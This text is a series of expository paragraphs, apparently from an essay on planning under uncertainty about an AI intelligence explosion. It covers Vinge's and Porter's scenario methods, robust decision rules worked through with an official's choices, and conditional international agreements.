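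Vinge said that planners often study only three or four scenarios, but that Porter's fuller method suited the singularity. The method becomes unwieldy, since ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations of answers. It also depends on asking the right questions. Porter hoped that people would build computer models of such futures, and added the programmers' warning "Garbage In, Garbage Out".

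Vinge used scenarios to decide what to watch for. He would bet against a singularity if engineers kept writing software by strict rules and large projects kept collapsing, but he would expect one if engineers turned to unpredictable, more biological methods. Today's leading AI systems learn from examples, and their designers can't fully predict what they will do, so events so far look more like his second scenario.

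Robust choice means preferring a policy that does acceptably well in every scenario over one that is best in some and terrible in others. Suppose the official could instead train civil servants to use AI advice, which is worth +1 whatever the chance that the single project is abused. Training is now the best choice under both cautious rules, with a worst expected value of +1 and a largest regret of 4. Under the permissive rule, she may still back the single project, because it does better than training if the chance of abuse is below 18 per cent. But she may no longer do nothing, because training is better at every probability in the range.

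MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend policies of this sort, which improve decisions in general or seem good in many possible futures. They add that little would be lost on much of the preparation if the intelligence explosion never came. But a policy is robust only across the futures that somebody has considered. The same training might help a future dictator's staff run the country more efficiently, and if the official had to weigh that possibility too, she would face complex cluelessness again.

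People can also make agreements that take effect only if a specified event happens. Governments might agree to restrict claims on resources in space once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They might also agree to treat an intelligence explosion as having begun when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Nobody has to predict when the event will happen, or even believe that it will. But these agreements would help only if the event happened early enough for people to act on it.
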